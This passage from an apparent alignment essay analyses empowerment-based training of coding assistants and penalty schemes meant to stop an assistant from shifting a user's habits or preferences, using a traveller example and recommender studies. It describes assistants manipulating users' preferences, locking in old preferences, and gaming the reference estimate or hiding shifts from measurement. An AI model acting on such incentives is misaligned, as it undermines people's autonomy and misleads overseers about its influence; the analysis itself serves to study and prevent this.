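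For each program in the training data, the method picks a random point and looks at the text that follows. A language model estimates how likely that text is, given only the code so far. Empower selects the longest stretch that satisfies

−log π̂(stretch | code so far) < η

where π̂ is the language model's probability and η is a threshold set by the developer. The assistant then learns to produce exactly this stretch. The negative logarithm is a rough estimate, from a single sample, of the entropy of what the person might write, and entropy is an upper bound on effective empowerment. Predictable text is therefore certain to have low empowerment if the estimate is right, but unpredictable text may have low empowerment too.

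The language model Gemma-3-27B-it wrote the training data, which consisted of attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The method has therefore not yet been trained on human writing, although its description assumes human text. The same model played the human programmer in the main simulation, which used 554 problems from a coding benchmark. Three assistants trained with Empower helped the simulated programmer solve more problems than the alternatives did, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a set number of words or word fragments. With one of the three, the success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative. The 2025 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average increase of 192% over one trained alternative, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version does not include this figure. Because the same model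 wrote the training data and played the user, the simulation may overstate how well the assistant would anticipate a real person, but Empower also had the highest success rate when a different model played the user.

Ellis and colleagues then tested one assistant with 18 people. Each participant worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One used Empower, and the other was an untrained version limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

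| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The reported p-value for overall preference, 0.015, matches a one-sided test of 14 people against 4, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, but Empower made far fewer, so each person accepted about 17 from it and about 21 from the untrained assistant. In the study, Empower could suggest text with an estimated probability as low as 6%, while the minimum in the simulation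 was 80%, so the two sets of results describe assistants that behave quite differently.

Empower's reference cannot change during training because the programs and the language model that scores them are both fixed, so an assistant trained this way gets no reward for making a programmer's habits more favourable. But the reference describes what a language model can predict rather than any particular person's default policy. The experiments did not measure whether programmers' habits changed, and 15 minutes with each assistant would have been too short to show a change. They also did not compare the method with an assistant rewarded under a moving default, so they provide no evidence that a fixed reference prevents default shifts.

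The protection could also disappear after release. If a developer retrained the assistant on code that people had written with its help, the training data would include suggestions they had accepted. Text that the assistant had made common would then look more predictable, and the next version would learn to write more of it.

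## Penalising an assistant for changing the default

With a fixed default, an assistant neither gains nor loses when a person's habits change. This removes the incentive to change them, but the score no longer describes how the person lives now. A second remedy lets the score follow the person's current default policy and charges the assistant for moving it:

score under p0 − λ D(p0, r)

Here p0 is the current default, r is the reference default, D measures the distance between them, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. We first take r to be the traveller's habit before the assistant arrived.

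### A penalty based on KL divergence

Suppose the traveller has the 85% office habit and four equally frequent goals, exp(β) is 21, and the road to the friend's house is closed. Reopening the road adds 0.057 to the score. Changing the habit to one third for each open place adds 0.151, but the new habit has a KL divergence of 0.953 from the old one. If the penalty is λ times this divergence, reopening the road is the better move when λ is above 0.098, and the penalty exceeds the gain from the new habit when λ is above 0.158.

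These thresholds apply only to that shift, and the assistant can choose a smaller one. The table shows the best shift for the assistant at several values of λ, with the road still closed.

| λ | Habit moved, in percentage points | Rise in score | Rise after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.127 | 0.090 |
| 0.158 | 25 | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
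| 10 | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

At a λ of 0.158, the full shift scores zero, but a shift of 25 points still scores higher than reopening the road. Reopening the road scores higher than any change of habit only when λ is above about 0.25. Even then, an assistant with time for both would do both.

No finite λ removes the incentive completely. If the assistant moves one point of habit from the office to the library and the pool, half to each, the score rises by 0.0071 and the KL divergence is 0.0005. If it moves two points, the score rises by 0.0138 and the divergence is 0.0021. Doubling the shift roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. As the shift gets smaller, the penalty shrinks faster than the gain, so the gain from a small enough shift always exceeds the penalty.

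*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a language model whose KL divergence from its starting version grows as it learns to earn a reward. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward should grow in proportion to it, because the starting version wasn't optimised for that reward and so is unlikely to be at a maximum. The same is true of a person's old habit, unless that habit already has the highest score.

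A high λ keeps the remaining shift small. But at a λ of 1, the assistant would still shift the person's habit by six points, and an auditor would need most of two years of one person's daily journeys to detect even a ten-point shift.

### A penalty on the amount of habit moved

A designer can instead make the penalty proportional to how much probability the assistant moves from one place to another. The penalty per unit is then the same for the first small shift as for any later one. With the road closed, the first shift that raises the score fastest moves probability from the friend's house, where it is useless, to the library or the pool. This raises the score by 0.82 per unit of probability moved. Later shifts raise it by less, so no change of habit raises the score by more than its penalty once λ exceeds about 0.82. If all four roads are open, the probability has to come from the office,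 which loses some value, and the threshold is about 0.73.

A penalty is exact if some finite weight is enough to enforce the rule behind it. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains why smooth penalties are generally not exact. A smooth penalty is flat at the permitted point, so that point can be the best one only if the original objective is also flat there. A penalty proportional to how far a habit moves has a sharp corner at the reference, so with enough weight it can outweigh a gain that begins with the smallest change.

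The threshold still varies from person to person. For an open place that the traveller never thinks of, the first step raises the score at a rate of 1.64, minus whatever the other place loses. A λ of 0.85 would therefore stop every shift for this traveller but not for someone with a narrower habit. The KL penalty is too strong for such a place, because any new habit of going there makes the divergence infinite. An assistant that opened a new road would have to stop the person from ever getting used to it. Yet the KL penalty stays finite when the assistant reduces an existing habit to zero, even though the person would then never choose that place in the model.

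Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose capping an AI system's influence instead of penalising it. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI system with those under a reference policy, and limit both the difference at each step and its sum over time. Their paper is a theoretical sketch that leaves open how to measure the difference, where to set the limits and which reference policy to use. They suggest that the reference could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

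A cap avoids the need to choose λ, but an assistant can use all of its allowance. Suppose a designer lets the assistant move ten points of the traveller's habit while the road is closed. The best use takes five points each from the friend's house and the office, and gives five each to the library and the pool. This adds 0.062, slightly more than reopening the road, and leaves the friend's house with no habit, so reopening the road afterwards would add nothing. If the cap limits the sum over time, a lasting ten-point change uses up some of the allowance every day, so the assistant must eventually reverse it even if the person likes the new habit.

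After the ten-point move, the traveller's habit is 80% for the office, 10% each for the library and the pool, and 0% for the friend's house. A cap just under nine points would make reopening the road the better single move.

### A penalty tested on simulated users

The fullest test of such a penalty concerns preferences rather than habits. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how it would change its users, and to train recommenders that avoid unwanted changes.

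Preferences cannot be observed directly, so the researchers assumed a known rule linking them to choices. Under this rule, the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's share of the recommendations multiplied by the exponential of its value to the user. This has the same form as the model of limited rationality, with the recommendations in place of the default policy. The researchers trained a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate each user's next preferences. To test a new recommender, they let it make a recommendation, drew a simulated choice from the network's prediction, added both to the user's history and repeated these steps. They used further networks to infer a user's initial preferences and estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

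Carroll, Dragan and colleagues listed two "safe shifts" in preferences and treated large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. The first was no change from the initial preferences. The second was the "natural" change that would occur if a recommender showed items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

The distance measure is the value of the user's chosen items under their actual preferences minus the value of those items under the safe preferences. Unlike KL divergence, it can be negative. Adding the penalties to the usual objective therefore rewards the recommender for engagement under each of the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The experiments weighted all three equally.

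The simulated users started with similar preferences, represented as directions on a circle. They gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable in two regions of the circle, which allowed more engagement, and the most predictable region was far from where they started. The researchers chose this arrangement so that manipulating users would increase engagement. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories for recommenders that considered only the next step and for recommenders that planned further ahead.

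| Engagement judged by | One step, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | One step, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Published sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pushed users' preferences into one region, and by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing were worth almost nothing to them. With the penalty, preferences stayed closer to both safe shifts. The summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but engagement under current preferences fell by about 30%, more than the paper's phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests.

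The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in the sum shows that the training worked, but not that the users were better off. The separate finding that their preferences moved less is more informative.

Those recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users. It would be safer for a company to train on a learned model of its users, so the researchers tested that too. On the original simulated users, the resulting recommenders scored a sum of 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the sum for the unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true value. It also estimated that recommender's engagement under natural preferences at 1.48, but the true figure was −1.83. In this test, the model's errors were much larger for the recommender that manipulated its users than for the one that didn't.

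Simulated users cannot show how real preferences change, or whether a real recommender would find manipulation worthwhile. These users always had to choose something, and their preferences responded only to what they expected to see next. The method still worked with a moderately wrong rule for how preferences produce choices, but larger errors made the estimates worse. Half of the training data came from a nearly random recommender, which made the "natural" shift easier to estimate than it might be on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices, which also prevents an auditor from separating habit from utility.

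For the traveller, a similar objective would add up the current score, the score under the old habit and the score under the habit they would have had without the assistant. If the last two habits are the same, reopening the road adds 0.057 three times, or 0.171, and changing the habit adds 0.151 once. Reopening the road becomes the better single move, though changing the habit still earns its full reward.

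### Keeping people from changing themselves

Suppose all four roads are open and the traveller drops the office routine without help, ending with an even habit. The score rises by 0.180, but the new habit has a KL divergence of 0.901 from the old one. At a λ of 0.25, the penalty is 0.225, so the assistant loses 0.045 for a change the traveller made alone, and would have scored higher by talking them out of it.

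A stricter penalty makes this worse. If λ is high enough, every change of habit lowers the penalised score, including changes that people make for themselves. With a penalty of 0.85 per unit of habit moved, the traveller's new routine lowers the assistant's penalised score by 0.330.

The 2022 paper on recommenders warns against a system that tries to keep preferences static. In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues call a related effect "reward lock-in". In their example, a system learns Bob's preferences while he believes conspiracy theories. If he later stops believing them by chance, the best policy under his initial preferences is to convert him back. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept his preferences from changing, he may repeat the old ones. Updating the traveller's reference default every year has the same weakness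 if the assistant has spent the year preserving the old habit.

The usual reply is to penalise the assistant only for the difference from what would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) test whether a system has an incentive to interfere by removing the reward for the task, leaving only the side-effect term, and asking whether the system could do better than by following its baseline policy. If the penalty is measured from the traveller's old habit, an assistant that does nothing is penalised for the traveller's own changes and could do better by preventing them. Measuring from the habit the traveller would have had without the assistant removes this incentive, because doing nothing then carries no penalty and no other policy can do better.

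That reference can still make the assistant undo the effects of its own help, as when the simulated system in the 2018 experiments rescued a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt. Suppose the assistant reopens the road and the traveller starts visiting the friend more often, so that ten points of habit move from the office to the friend. The score rises by a further 0.047, but the penalty, at 0.85 per unit, is 0.085. The assistant therefore gains 0.038 by discouraging the extra visits, and it keeps its credit for the road.

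The reply also depends on an estimate of the person's habit without the assistant, which nobody can check for an individual. If the traveller's office habit would have fallen to 70% anyway but the designer's estimate stays at 85%, the assistant is penalised for 15 points of change that it did not cause, and it again has an incentive to prevent the change. The no-assistant habit is also not always worth protecting. Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline is insufficient where existing preferences involve harm such as addiction, because intervention may then be needed to preserve a person's agency.

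### Influencing the estimate

The penalty depends on estimates of both the current and the reference default. If the designer uses the same estimate of the current default for the score and the penalty, an assistant that hides a shift in the default also hides the resulting gain in the score. The assistant benefits from hiding the shift when the score and the penalty use different data, for example if the score uses the person's success rate and the penalty uses recorded destinations.

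The assistant can manipulate the reference more easily. Suppose the designer estimates it from journeys during the assistant's first month. If the assistant suggests places other than the office and the traveller accepts on 30% of mornings, the recorded office share falls from 57% to 40%. The assistant can later shift the measured habit by 17 points without being penalised.

Farquhar and colleagues say that, in their path-specific method, the estimate of how the protected part of the world would have developed must not depend on any consequence of the system's action. An estimate based on records from the assistant's first month does not meet this requirement.

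### Choosing λ without knowing which changes are welcome

Two travellers with the same 85% office habit may have such different goals that an even habit helps one and harms the other. If the designer weights the goals equally, evening out the habit raises both travellers' scores by the same amount and moves their habits the same distance, so no value of λ makes the assistant treat them differently.

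λ is also hard to set in the sensitive environments that Lindner and colleagues describe, which probably include a person's life over several years. A system with a high λ does nothing, because almost anything it does takes the world far from the baseline. With a low λ, it can act, but it can also cause the harm that the penalty was meant to prevent. In the extreme case, the designer forbids any departure from the natural course of change. When Carroll and colleagues examined this rule in 2024, doing nothing was the only policy it allowed in most of their examples.

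Consent can supply the missing information. If the traveller asks for an even habit, the designer can make that habit the reference, which gives the assistant a reason to help them reach it. Kanwal and Tran suggest checking afterwards that the person does not prefer a readily available alternative. But an assistant that has changed what the person wants may also have changed their answer, so this test also needs a limit on the assistant's influence.

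### Compared with a fixed default

The table shows what an assistant gains or loses under a fixed default and under two versions of the penalty. The penalty is 0.85 per unit of habit moved. All four roads are open in the last two rows. The no-assistant habit is the old one unless the traveller was about to change it.

| What the assistant does | Fixed default | Penalty from the old habit | Penalty from the no-assistant habit |
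|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens the road | +0.057 | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Makes the habit even | 0 | −0.330 | −0.330 |
| Stops the traveller from making it even | 0 | +0.330 | −0.690 |

A fixed default makes the assistant indifferent to habits. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from trying to leave habits alone. Indifference is safer than a penalty measured from the old habit because it gives the assistant no reason to hold anyone back, but it doesn't protect habits from accidental changes to them. When the assistant reopened the road in a way that narrowed the traveller's office habit to 94%, the fixed-default score still rose by 0.057. Under either penalty, the assistant would have lost about 0.10.

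A designer could combine the two by computing the score with a fixed default and also penalising distance from an estimate of the no-assistant habit. Changing the habit would then not raise the score, so a small λ is enough, and even under a KL penalty the assistant would gain nothing from shifting the habit. With a λ of 0.1 per unit of habit moved, the assistant would keep most of its credit for reopening the road, but would score higher if it did so without narrowing the habit. It would still have a slight reason to discourage visits to the friend, unless the designer exempted habits that people form by using a new option.
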